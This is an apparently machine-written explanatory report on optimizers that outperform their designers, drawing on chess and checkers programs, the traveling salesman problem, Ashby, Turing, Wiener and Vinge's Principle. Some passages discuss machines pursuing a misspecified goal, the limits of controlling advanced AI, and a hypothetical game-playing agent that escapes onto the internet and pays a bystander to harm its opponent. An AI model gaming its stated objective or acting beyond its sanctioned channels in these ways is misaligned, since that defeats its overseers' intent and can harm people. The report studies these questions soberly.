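# Delegating search to an optimizer that outperforms its designer: what can no longer be predicted and what can still be specified

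## Handing over a question instead of supplying an answer

People who want a better answer than they can find themselves sometimes build a machine to look for it. A delivery company that wants short routes for its trucks and a chess programmer who wants strong moves do much the same thing. They write down what would count as a good answer, run a program that works through possible answers, and accept the one it returns.

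An optimizer is a process that searches a set of candidates for one that ranks high by some criterion. The criterion is the rule that ranks or accepts candidates, such as "wins the game" or "is a valid proof of this theorem". The designer is the person or group that builds the optimizer and gives it a question. An optimizer outperforms its designer when it finds answers that score higher by the criterion than any the designer could find with the time and tools available. The definition includes this limit because a person with pencil, paper and enough time could carry out any computation a computer can.

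A designer who already knew the best answer would have little reason to build an optimizer to find it. Delegating the search therefore means not knowing the answer in advance. The designer still knows the criterion for judging answers, and the argument that follows is about how far that can make up for not knowing the answer itself.

### Storing answers and searching for them

The simplest way to get right answers from a machine is to store them in it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once imagined a world in which pocket calculators work this way. Experts type in facts such as "seven plus six is thirteen" for every pair of numbers from zero to one hundred, which comes to 10,201 pairs. Such a calculator returns an error when asked for two hundred plus two hundred. A real calculator has a circuit that carries out addition, so it can handle sums that nobody has typed in before.

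In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon considered a machine that plays from a similar table, a dictionary that lists the right move for every possible position. He put the number of positions at roughly 10^43 and dismissed the idea as impractical. Someone writing one entry per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^17 of them.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have won by looking up its programmers' moves in a dictionary, even if they had had time to write one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that such a machine would have made no stronger moves than its creators, who were not world champions. It would still beat its creators when they were tired or blundered under time pressure, and a dictionary compiled from several masters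 might beat each of them. But it could not contain a move better than the best one its contributors had thought of.

A search program gets around this limit because nobody tells it which moves to play. It tries each legal move, then each reply the opponent could make, then each answer to that reply, down to some depth. It scores the final positions and picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent replies as well as possible. The programmer supplies the rules, the definition of a win, and a rough way of scoring positions where the search stops.

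Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the same shift in *Why People Think Computers Can't*. In ordinary "do now" programming, the programmer has to imagine everything the program will do at each moment. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built in the late 1950s, instead used rules of the form "if what you have differs from what you want in this way, try this method to reduce the difference." The program applied a rule whenever its condition was met, so the programmers did not have to foresee when that would happen. Minsky credits this work with the first programs that solved problems in ways their programmers could not anticipate.

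Real chess machines mix the two approaches. Most carry an "opening book" of recorded first moves, much of it human knowledge. The variant Chess960 makes memorized openings nearly useless by shuffling the back-row pieces into one of 960 starting arrangements. In 2005 the program Shredder played two games of Chess960 against the Hungarian grandmaster Zoltán Almási and won both. Two games are a small sample, but the result is hard to reconcile with some people's suspicion that chess machines play well mainly because of their opening books.

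Some stored answers do exceed what people know. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist who helped build the chess machine Belle, produced tables of perfect play for endings with at most five pieces on the board. A program builds such tables by working backward. It starts with every checkmate position, marks every position from which a player can force one of those, and repeats the step until there is nothing left to mark. A program using the finished table only has to look up its moves, yet no person supplied the table's contents. In a later six-piece table, one ending with a rook and knight against two knights takes 262 moves to win. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through the moves and reported that a grandmaster understands them no better than someone who learned the game yesterday. A stored table can therefore outperform its designer if a search filled it in, but not if the designer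 filled it in from memory.

A chess program that has to stop searching at a fixed depth can miss what comes just after it. *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (2010) recounts a game in which Viswanathan Anand looked 11 moves ahead and saw a winning ending with a king and three pawns on each side. Many of the programs analyzing the game rated his move a blunder that allowed a draw. Anand judged the move better than those programs did, although by 2010 programs were stronger players overall.

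### The argument in "Building Something Smarter"

Yudkowsky's *Building Something Smarter*, a post of November 2, 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, disputes the suspicion that people cannot build anything smarter than themselves because a machine contains only what its builders put into it. Yudkowsky proposed thinking of intelligence as a search through possible chains of cause and effect for actions that lead to a future ranked high in some order of preference. If intelligence is such a search, its builders need to know how to search and what to search for, but not what the search will find.

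The post uses chess to make the case. There are too many positions for anyone to enter a good move for each, and even if someone could, the program would play no better than they do. To get a better player, the programmer has to write a search for winning moves, and can then no longer predict exactly which moves it will choose. A programmer who could always predict them could play just as well. But the programmer may still be able to predict that the moves will be good by a known criterion.

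Yudkowsky added a remark by his colleague Marcello Herreshoff that people run a program only when they don't know its output but do know something important about it. They would have no reason to run the program if they knew the output, and no use for the output if they knew nothing about it. For example, a person who multiplies two eight-digit numbers on a calculator knows that the result will be their product but does not know its digits. The remark is too strong as a rule about all programs, since people also run programs just to get a job done, but it describes a search well.

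According to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its local behavior, such as its response to a particular attack on its king, because it judged the distant consequences of a move more accurately than they could. They still had justified confidence in a non-local prediction that its moves would tend to steer the game toward positions that the rules of chess define as wins.

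Yudkowsky (2006) made this argument slightly before the post, in a draft chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, using politics as the example. Suppose a programmer is convinced that some political system would make people happier and richer, and builds an AI to put that system in place. The programmer's prediction may be wrong, but the AI can't revise it because it was given only the system to implement, not the goal the system was meant to serve. The chapter contrasts this with an imaginary case in which programmers who believe that the Sun goes around the Earth build an AI that reasons well from evidence. That AI can discover their mistake, provided the programmers understood inference better than they understood astronomy.

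This second pair of examples shows that the designer is still responsible for the criterion and the rules of inference. The designer writes both, so a mistake in either carries over into the machine. The machine works out the answer again from the evidence, so it need not repeat the designer's mistakes about the answer.

In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky held that engineers can get "a pretty damn good idea" of which designs will work before they test any of them. His argument requires something like this, because a designer who cannot foresee the machine's answers must have some other reason to trust it. When LessWrong readers later revisited the post in the thread *Seq Rerun Building Something Smarter*, one objected that having a good idea is not the same as knowing. The reader added that besides identifying the better of two designs, a test tells engineers whether their best attempt is good enough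 to trust, or whether they should spend more on it or give up. The first objection does little damage, because the argument requires only well-founded confidence, not certainty. The second is more serious, because a designer can be right that one search method is the best available and still not know whether it is good enough to rely on.

### A round trip through 15 cities

Chess is hard to reason about because no one knows for certain what the best move is in most positions. The traveling salesman problem with 15 cities is smaller and shows the structure more clearly. A driver wants the shortest route that visits each city exactly once and returns to the start.

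If the starting city is fixed, the driver can visit the other 14 in 14 × 13 × 12 × … × 1 orders, written 14!, which is 87,178,291,200. That count includes every loop twice, once in each direction, so there are half as many different tours, or 43,589,145,600.

The criterion is simple to state, since a shorter total distance is better. It is also easy to apply. A tour has 15 legs, so someone with a table of distances can find its length with 14 additions. But nobody can look at the map and confidently name the best tour. Measuring every tour at one per second, without stopping, would take almost 1,400 years.

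If a designer draws the best tour they can and stores it in a computer, the machine is exactly as good at this problem as they are. The designer does better by writing a program that searches for the tour. The simplest such program measures every tour and keeps the shortest, which takes about 12 hours at a million tours per second.

In 1962, Richard Bellman and, separately, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster method. It builds up the answer from partial trips. For each group of cities and each city in the group, the program finds the shortest path that leaves the start, passes through the whole group and ends at that city. To do so, it considers every city that could come second to last, takes the shortest path to that city from its earlier results, and adds one leg. With 15 cities this takes fewer than a million additions, which a computer does in a moment.

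Herreshoff's remark applies here. Before running the program, the designer knows that the tour it returns will visit every city once and be no longer than any tour they could draw, but not which city comes after the first. The distances and the criterion already determine the answer, but that doesn't mean anyone knows it. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* makes the same observation about chess. The rules imply that every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play correctly, but the paper treats this as a proof that an answer exists, since there is no practical method for determining which of the three a given position is.

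How hard the result is to check depends on the claim. To check whether the returned tour is shorter than a given length, such as that of the driver's current route, the designer adds up the legs and compares. Confirming that it is the shortest of all is harder, because that claim also concerns the other 43,589,145,599 tours, and the returned list of cities contains no information about them. The designer would have to search again or find a proof that no tour can be shorter. Most people would do neither. They would rely on the reasoning that shows the method cannot skip a better tour, and on the program implementing that method correctly.

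### The separate claims in the argument

The argument sounds like a single thought, but it consists of several claims, and one can hold while another fails.

1. A machine can outperform the person who built it. Anyone who thinks that a program only gives back what its programmer put in will deny this.
2. If it does outperform the designer, the designer cannot predict its exact answer.
3. The designer can still predict the outcome, in the sense of knowing that the answer will be good by the criterion, and can have grounds for trusting the system before seeing what it does.
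4. The designer can state the criterion without knowing what will satisfy it. For the tour one line is enough, and for chess the rules define a win. Someone who wants a machine to make people better off has no such definition to copy out, and a stated criterion that falls short of what they want may do more harm the harder the machine searches.
5. The machine really searches by the criterion that the designer stated. In the tour program the criterion is a line of code that anyone can read. A system that gets its behavior from training has no such line to point to.
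6. Somebody can check the answer, or at least enough about it to act on, without being able to find it themselves.

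## How a machine can outperform the person who built it

People who doubt that a machine can outperform its builder often cite Ada Lovelace. In 1843, she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people know how to order it to perform.

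Later versions of the remark often add the word "only", which Lovelace did not use. In the same notes she pointed out that the engine could work out a formula nobody had worked out before, provided somebody knew which operations to carry out. Her example was the Moon. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for small disturbances in its motion, but their values agreed exactly for only 101. Lovelace expected the engine to eliminate the kind of calculation errors that caused such disagreements. So she allowed that a machine could calculate more accurately than people, as long as people supplied the method.

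### The objection and Turing's answer

A more serious argument is that people determine everything a computer produces, because its output depends only on the program they wrote and the input they supplied. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, took this position in *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that except when it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). In his view, any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules that the programmer specified.

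This does not yet show that a machine cannot outperform its designer. Samuel rejected that conclusion, since he had written a checkers program that played better than he did. The argument needs one more step, which Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, gives to an imaginary critic: the device can select only what its designer made it to select, so it can do no more than the designer can. That follows only if designers also possess every consequence of what they put into a machine.

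In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing reported that machines often took him by surprise, largely because he had been hasty in calculating what to expect. He foresaw that a critic would credit the surprise to a creative act of his own and not to the machine. So he also attacked an assumption he thought lay behind the objection, that when a fact comes to mind, all its consequences come with it. Turing wrote that the assumption is often useful but that people easily forget it is false. Anyone who makes it will see no value in merely working out consequences, which is what a search program does.

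*What Got Lost in Translation*, from the University of Birmingham, calls it peculiar that Turing turned Lovelace's point about originating something into a question about surprising him. The criticism is fair, because a faulty machine can surprise its owner without originating anything worthwhile. But Turing's point about consequences doesn't depend on surprise. A machine can beat its designers by working out consequences of what they wrote that they haven't worked out themselves, whether or not its moves count as original.

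### Ashby's selection in two stages

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, proposed building an amplifier for intelligence. He thought it was misguided to look for a genius to solve society's problems, since intelligence tests found nobody with an IQ above 200. He compared this to the Roman Empire looking for stronger slaves to meet its need for physical strength, when no slave could match a steam engine.

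Ashby first had to say what the machine would amplify. He chose selection rather than the production of ideas, because random processes already produce ideas in abundance. A child who doodles might write down cos²x + sin²x = 1. The equation has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 characters, about 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of colliding air molecules stand for binary digits, the molecules in a cubic centimeter of air spell out the equation more than 100,000 times a second. Both the molecules and the child also produce false equations. A child who learns mathematics writes fewer equations, because the child stops writing the false ones. For Ashby, solving a problem therefore means selecting the right answer from a large set.

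One stoker shoveling coal can keep a whole factory running, even though no lever or pulley gives out more work than a person puts in. Ashby suggested that medieval engineers might have concluded from this limit that no machine could amplify a person's power, and the critic's argument is similar. The stoker spends a little energy lifting coal into the furnace, and the burning coal releases much more. Each stage conserves energy, but the second can involve far more of it than the first. Similarly, a designer can make a small selection that sets a larger one going. A gardener who picks a sieve, for example, does not have to pick each stone out of the soil.

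Ashby quantified this with the example of a telephone call. Suppose he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a 1-bit selection, the amount needed to decide between two equal alternatives. His secretary then looks up Green's number in a directory of 50,000 numbers, which is a 15.6-bit selection because 2^15.6 is about 50,000. Both have selected Green, but from sets of very different sizes, so a 1-bit selection has determined a 15.6-bit one.

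The other 14.6 bits came from whoever compiled the directory, matching names to numbers and putting the names in alphabetical order. Because the names are in order, the secretary can find Green with about 16 comparisons by repeatedly halving the part of the directory that is left. In an unordered list she would have to read about 25,000 entries on average. The example shows that a small choice can control a large selection, but looking up a telephone number takes little intelligence. For a machine to outperform its designer, the second stage has to find something that nobody has written down.

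Ashby had built a machine of that kind, the homeostat. It has four electrical units that affect one another, each with a needle. If the needles don't settle at their central positions, the machine keeps changing its internal connections, using values from a table of random numbers, until they do. Ashby provided about 300,000 combinations without knowing which would work, so he specified what counted as success and left the machine to find a combination that achieved it. If only one of the 300,000 had worked, finding it would have been a selection of about 18 bits.

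He hoped to apply the same principle to society. The designer might ask for an economic organization that stays stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and no family earning less than £500 a year, and a machine would search for one. Nobody has built such a machine, and the homeostat is far from being one.

### Random moves and won games

Ashby had presented a related argument in 1952 at one of the Macy conferences on cybernetics. He asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, and argued that it could if it varied its play at random and kept the variations that won. Such a machine can find moves that its designer could not have supplied, because neither the random variation nor the results of the games depend on how well the designer plays. The engineers Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner objected that randomness adds no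 information.

They were right about the random source. A table of random numbers contains nothing about chess, and a machine could just as well work through the same variations in order. Turing compared the two methods on the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only solution is 81, which counting up from 51 reaches on the 31st try, while drawing numbers at random takes 149 tries on average. With either method, the test determines the answer. Turing still preferred random search for learning machines, because he expected many satisfactory solutions and because an orderly search might start in a long stretch without any.

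Ashby's chess player tests its ways of playing through the results of its games. If a game can only end in a win or a loss, its result carries at most 1 bit of information. A machine with 1,024 possible ways of playing would need 10 bits to single out the best, and therefore at least ten results. In practice it would need many more, because good play sometimes loses and most results reveal little about most of the alternatives. Turing noted the same limit for a machine that learns only from rewards and punishments, which cannot receive more bits of information than the number of rewards and punishments it is given.

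The objection shows that random variation is not enough, but Ashby's machine also learns from results, which carry information about chess. The introduction to a later reprint of Ashby's papers concludes that the true designer of such a machine is its builder together with the environment that sends it information.

### Measuring the selection

Ashby's bits measure how much a selection narrows a set of possibilities. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, extended the idea to cases where some answers are better than others. Optimization power expresses how improbable so good a result would be under random choice. If there are N possible outcomes and K of them are at least as good as the one the optimizer reached, its optimization power in bits is

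log₂(N/K), which is the same as −log₂(K/N).

K/N is the chance that a random pick would do at least as well, and each additional bit halves that chance. In the telephone example, N is 50,000 and K is 1, which gives Ashby's 15.6 bits.

The round trip through 15 cities has 43,589,145,600 different tours. If one of them is shorter than all the rest, a program that finds it scores about 35.3 bits. If the designer's best attempt is the 43,589th shortest tour, it is in the top millionth and scores about 19.9 bits, 15.4 fewer than the program.

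These extra bits come from computation, since nothing new enters the computer while the program runs. The designer had the table of distances and the method but had not done the additions. As the objection holds, everything in the answer follows from what the designer put in, yet the designer could not have given the answer. A machine that learns by playing people has a second source, feedback from its environment, because its opponents' replies can reveal weaknesses in its play that its designer never noticed.

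Optimization power does not measure how much work a result took. Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the measure ignores the number of trials, and one of them compared two tasks. In the first, a program has to output 10 million identical bits. Only two outputs qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code are enough. In the second, the bits have to form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. More outputs qualify, so success scores lower, but most people would call the task much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it. For someone who could only try outputs at random and learn whether each one passed, the first task would be harder.

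His reply is reasonable, but it means the measure describes the result and not the ability behind it. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot could then do things Einstein could not, but nobody would call him more intelligent. The score also depends on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which can represent what would happen if nobody acted. Even a weak chess player looks powerful compared with random legal moves, so comparing a designer with a machine requires scoring both against the same default.

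One of Ashby's examples shows how much the number of tests needed to reach the same result can vary. Suppose a problem has 1,000 components, each with 100 possible values, and only one combination is right. Finding it takes about 6,644 bits of optimization power. If the machine can test only complete combinations, there are 100^1000 to search, too many for any computer. If it can test each component separately, it needs at most 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day at one per second. A designer who finds a way to split up a problem like this can make the search feasible without knowing any part of the answer.

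People also differ in how they assign credit. Yudkowsky observed that when people can see an obvious program for solving many problems, they give all its solutions together no more credit than they would give for writing the program. Building Deep Blue was a one-time effort for its programmers, but the machine had to search for good moves in every game. Someone who insists that a machine can only output what was put into it may be crediting the programmers in this way. This is defensible, but it doesn't affect whether the programmers could beat the machine.

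### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's own program is a good test of the objection because he described in detail what he put into it. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time, to play better than the person who wrote its program. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete, partly redundant list of features of a position that might matter. He did not specify how much weight each feature should have, or even whether it was good or bad.

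Samuel's checkers program ran on an IBM 704. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and further if a capture was imminent. It searched as a chess program does, scoring the positions it reached by adding up their weighted features. It could not search to the end of the game, because Samuel estimated that exploring every path would take 10^21 centuries, even at three billion moves per second.

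The program improved partly by remembering positions. Suppose it looks three moves ahead from a position and stores the resulting score. If it meets that position again in a later game, at the end of another three-move search, it can use the stored score. That score already accounts for three further moves, so the program is in effect looking six moves ahead. It stores the new score too, so later searches can reach further still. The program also adjusted the weights of its features with experience. It could play both sides of a game, which Samuel found especially useful early in learning. When it did, the rules determined who won, and the improvement came from computation alone.

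Samuel chose not to give the program standard openings or other human knowledge of good play, but he did have to specify its goal. He fixed in advance that having more pieces than the opponent was good. If he reversed the sign of that term, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning could only make it better at that game. He also had to make the program progress toward a win. With two kings against one, nearly every line of play eventually leads to a win, so a program that scores all wins equally may never actually win. Samuel solved this by shrinking a score slightly for each move it lay in the future, so that the program chose quick wins and slow losses.

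According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's checkers program was a milestone in AI research but never lived up to its reputation, and it left the false impression that checkers was a solved game. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, beat it in all four games they played by mail. These losses are consistent with the narrower claim that the program could outplay Samuel.

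### Wiener's two warnings

Samuel's 1960 statement was a reply to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the claim that nothing can come out of a machine that was not put into it. He cited checkers programs that could defeat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He thought people who made the claim often took it to mean that machines must always remain under human control, and so dismissed the dangers. He argued that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations, which can make them both effective and dangerous.

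Wiener's first warning was that although people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, they may not understand it before it has finished its task. Having a way to stop the machine is not enough if they don't know when to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which patients may have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they receive no information about the position of their limbs. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner may go bankrupt from the cost of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

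Wiener's other warning was that people who use a machine too fast to interrupt need to be certain that the purpose they give it is the one they want and not something that resembles it. His main example was a machine that learns to conduct a nuclear war. Since nobody can train it on real wars, it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning those games differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points at the cost of national survival. He had no experiments to support this warning, but AI researchers later found many cases of the problem.

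Samuel denied that the machine had purposes of its own, and much of what he wrote holds for his checkers program. He decided what counted as success, and nothing the program learned could change that. Its moves followed from the rules and procedures he gave it, but he could not have worked out those moves himself during a game. He also wrote that a machine cannot do anything until somebody has instructed it how to proceed. He had instructed the checkers program how to improve, without knowing what good play would turn out to be.

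His reply does not refute either of Wiener's warnings. Even if a machine's subsidiary aims follow from its programmer's rules, the programmer may not recognize them in time. The person who chooses the goal may also choose the wrong one, so the bottle factory can ruin its owner even though it has no will.

Samuel and Wiener both kept their positions. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Wiener used Samuel's program in *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated 1963, to ask whether a creator can play a real game against its own creature. A limited creator can play such a game and may lose, but an omniscient one cannot, because it would already know the best line of play.

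Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and accused people who shared them of blaming computers for human failings. He preferred Wiener's 1952 view, which he considered still valid, that the danger lay in machines that embody people's own stupidities and shortcomings rather than in machines with a will of their own.

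## Why the exact answer cannot be predicted

In 1966 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with surgically enhanced intelligence and a wireless link to a huge database. Vinge never wrote the natural sequel, about the first human to receive such an enhancement. He once tried something similar, but the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law* quotes Vinge's account of this on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, many of them by Yudkowsky.

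Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them only as children or in disguise. Yudkowsky rephrased the lesson as Vinge's Law: a character can't be much smarter than the author, because the author would have to be that smart to know what the character would think. Authors can cheat by planting the means of solving a problem in an earlier chapter, or by choosing only puzzles that their character can solve. The novelist Larry Niven pointed out that they can also spend months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, but he still found superhumanly intelligent characters very hard to write.

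The blog post *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025) calls Campbell's verdict silly, since Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. A writer can describe a spaceship without knowing how to build one, and can report that a character found a brilliant chess move without knowing which move it was. But to include the move in the story, the writer has to find it.

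### The argument step by step

Vinge's Principle is the nonfiction counterpart of the law. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. A short proof by contradiction supports this. It starts from the assumption that a chess player can predict every move of a machine that outperforms them, soon enough to use the prediction.

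1. The player can then make those moves in the machine's place.
2. Anyone who makes the machine's moves in the machine's positions gets the machine's results.
3. So the player can play as well as the machine.
4. But the machine outperforms the player, which means that the player cannot play that well with the time and tools available.

The last two statements contradict each other, so the player cannot predict every move in time. The proof does not show which moves the player will miss, or how many, and its conclusion holds even if the player misses only one.

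The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave a more general version in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He defined unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take, even when its ultimate goals are known. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

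The step from making the same decisions to being equally smart is weaker than the corresponding step in chess, where a score settles whether two players are equally good. No single score settles whether two minds are equally smart. A person who foresees everything a system will do this afternoon can match it this afternoon but may still be hopeless at the tasks it takes on tomorrow. A later survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), noted that the proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence. Framing the argument in terms of outperforming avoids this problem but limits the argument to tasks with a criterion for comparing the person and the machine.

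The argument also applies only to tasks in which knowing the right action is enough to perform it. Anyone who knows the right chess move, delivery route or mathematical proof can write it down. Sprinting is an exception, because a spectator can predict that a sprinter will run straight to the finish line without being able to run as fast.

### Solved games, extra time and copies

The machine cannot outperform a player who already plays perfectly, so the argument does not apply to tic-tac-toe, the example in Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*. Anyone who has learned the basic strategies can hold a perfect opponent to a draw. Yampolskiy (2020) argued in *On Controllability of AI* that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but he granted that they can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code and explain everything it does.

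Vinge's Principle is therefore a claim about rich domains. *Rich domain*, an entry on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, defines a domain as rich if the range of possible strategies is too large and irregular for the predictor to find all the best ones, and the known rules do not let the predictor easily rule out that some event will happen or that the agent will reach some goal. Both conditions depend on who is predicting. Chess is rich for humans, but tic-tac-toe is rich only for small children.

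A game that computers have solved can still surprise and challenge people. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes the ending with king and queen against king and rook. Players had assumed that the rook had to stay near its king. Ken Thompson's tables of perfect play showed that it could often move away, harass the other side from a distance and delay its capture by up to 31 moves. In 1978 Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win the ending within the 50 moves allowed by the rules. Browne failed, studied the ending at length, tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move.

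Even with only four pieces on the board, a grandmaster could not overcome perfect defense until he had studied it. Later tables cover every position with up to seven pieces, take up 140 terabytes and include wins that last 545 moves. Nobody can memorize them, so a person without access to the tables cannot use the computer's solutions.

The exception for simple games also requires that the machine be able to act only by making moves on the board. Arbital's discussion of tic-tac-toe gives a far-fetched example of a player that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* extends the point to nearly everything outside such games, but it is an unfinished draft and offers little support for such a broad claim.

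Someone with enough time could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by carrying out its computations on paper, a possibility raised by a reader of Arbital's entry on Vinge's Principle. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. At one position per second, a person would need more than 1,100 years to predict one move, which is too late to use the prediction in the game. A player who had 1,100 years for every move could also play as well as Deep Blue, so the machine would no longer have an advantage.

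If the program always gives the same output for the same input, anyone with a copy and an equally fast computer can find out its move in any position. They can also play that move, as people who cheat at chess do. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) presents statistics on how closely players' moves match a chess program's, developed partly to help test suspicions of cheating.

Running a copy of the optimizer to find out its answer means carrying out the same search. There is good reason to run the copy first, since it can produce the answer before anyone has to act on it. But the designer has then learned the answer from the machine, not predicted it.

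### How many moves a weaker player can predict

Yampolskiy acknowledged that people can still predict a superintelligence better than chance. Brcic and Yampolskiy later asked how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough. The proof by contradiction does not help answer that question, but a slightly longer calculation, original to this report, gives a limit.

Suppose the machine makes T moves in a game, and a player can predict each of them correctly with probability p. Let G be the machine's advantage, meaning its chance of beating some opponent minus the player's best chance of beating the same opponent. Now let the player copy the machine by making whatever move they predict it would make. As long as the predictions are right, the player's game is the same as the one the machine would have played. The chance of at least one wrong prediction is no greater than the sum of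 the chances for the separate moves, which is T(1 − p). Copying can therefore lower the player's chance of winning, compared with the machine's, by at most T(1 − p). But however the player chooses moves, they fall short of the machine by at least G. So T(1 − p) must be at least G, which means that

p ≤ 1 − G/T.

Chess ratings give a realistic value for G. On the Elo scale, a player rated x points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−x/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. Suppose a club player rated 1600 and a program rated 3200 each play an opponent rated 2400, the rating an International Master needs. The program's expected score is 0.99 and the club player's is 0.01, so G is 0.98. In a game of 40 moves, p is then at most 1 − 0.98/40, or about 97.5%. By this argument alone, the club player could still predict 39 of the program's 40 moves despite being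 almost certain to lose.

The limit is that high because it allows for the worst case, in which nearly every game contains exactly one wrong prediction and that mistake loses the game. If errors are instead independent across moves, the chance of predicting all 40 moves correctly is p^40. This chance can be at most 1 − G, or 0.02, so p can be at most about 90.7%.

The limit on prediction depends heavily on the number of moves, T. Someone who loses at chess may still predict most of the winner's moves, because a game has many of them. A machine that returns a single answer makes one move, so T is 1 and p can be no higher than 1 − G. If the machine finds a valid proof 99% of the time and the designer finds one 1% of the time, the designer can predict the machine's exact proof at most 2% of the time.

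Yampolskiy suggested as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. The calculation partly supports this, since the minimum error rate, G/T, is proportional to the machine's advantage. The actual rate can be much higher, as it appears to be in chess.

Regan and Haworth compared moves from human tournament games with the moves ranked first by Rybka 3, the top-rated chess program from 2007 to 2010. They skipped the first eight turns, repeated positions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. In games from 2006 to 2009, players rated about 2700 chose Rybka's top-ranked move 56.3% of the time, compared with 53.1% for players rated 2500 and 42.9% for players rated 1600.

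These rates are far below 97.5%, but they don't measure prediction directly. The players were trying to win their own games, and someone asked to guess Rybka's moves might do better. Still, lack of skill cannot fully explain the disagreement. Regan and Haworth put Rybka's strength at the search depth they used between about 2650 and 2700, so the strongest players in the sample were roughly its equals, and they still chose a different move 44% of the time.

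Chess programs also choose different moves from one another. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared strong versions of Stockfish, a traditional search program, and Leela, which evaluates positions with a neural network trained on games against itself. The two programs chose the same move in only 47% of positions.

Much of this disagreement probably does no harm, because many positions have several good moves. If five moves are about equally good, Regan and Haworth expect each to be chosen about 20% of the time. Other moves are forced. A player in check may have only one legal reply, and for a player who has just lost a piece, recapturing may be the only sensible reply. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Leela and the models they trained matched human moves more often as the gap between the best move and the second best grew. A weak player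 can foresee many of a strong program's forced moves.

### Surprising moves from weaker players

People cannot predict every move of a machine that outperforms them, but being unable to predict a machine does not show that it is better than they are.

In their main experiment, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried to predict the moves of ordinary players on the chess website Lichess. Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of the moves, depending on its search depth and the players' ratings, and the best version of Leela matched 46%. They then trained a family of neural networks called Maia to predict human moves, using 12 million games for each of nine rating levels. The best Maia network was right about 53% of the time. Much stronger players and specially trained predictors both fail to predict a large share of amateurs' moves.

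Arbital calls the broader condition cognitive uncontainability, which means that people cannot anticipate all the strategies an agent might use. The standard reason is that the agent is more intelligent than they are, but an agent that is less competent overall can also surprise people by searching among options they find hard to handle. The Alignment Forum entry mentions an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the better ones. It was used to design a clock circuit and produced one that used transistors as a radio. The algorithm contained far less knowledge of electronics than any engineer has, but engineers would not normally have considered such a design for a clock. In a stronger form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that people don't know, so they would not recognize its strategy as good even if they saw it in advance.

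Being surprised by a machine's answer gives a designer little evidence about the answer's quality. The answer may be better than anything the designer could have found, or it may only be unfamiliar.

### Chaos and chance

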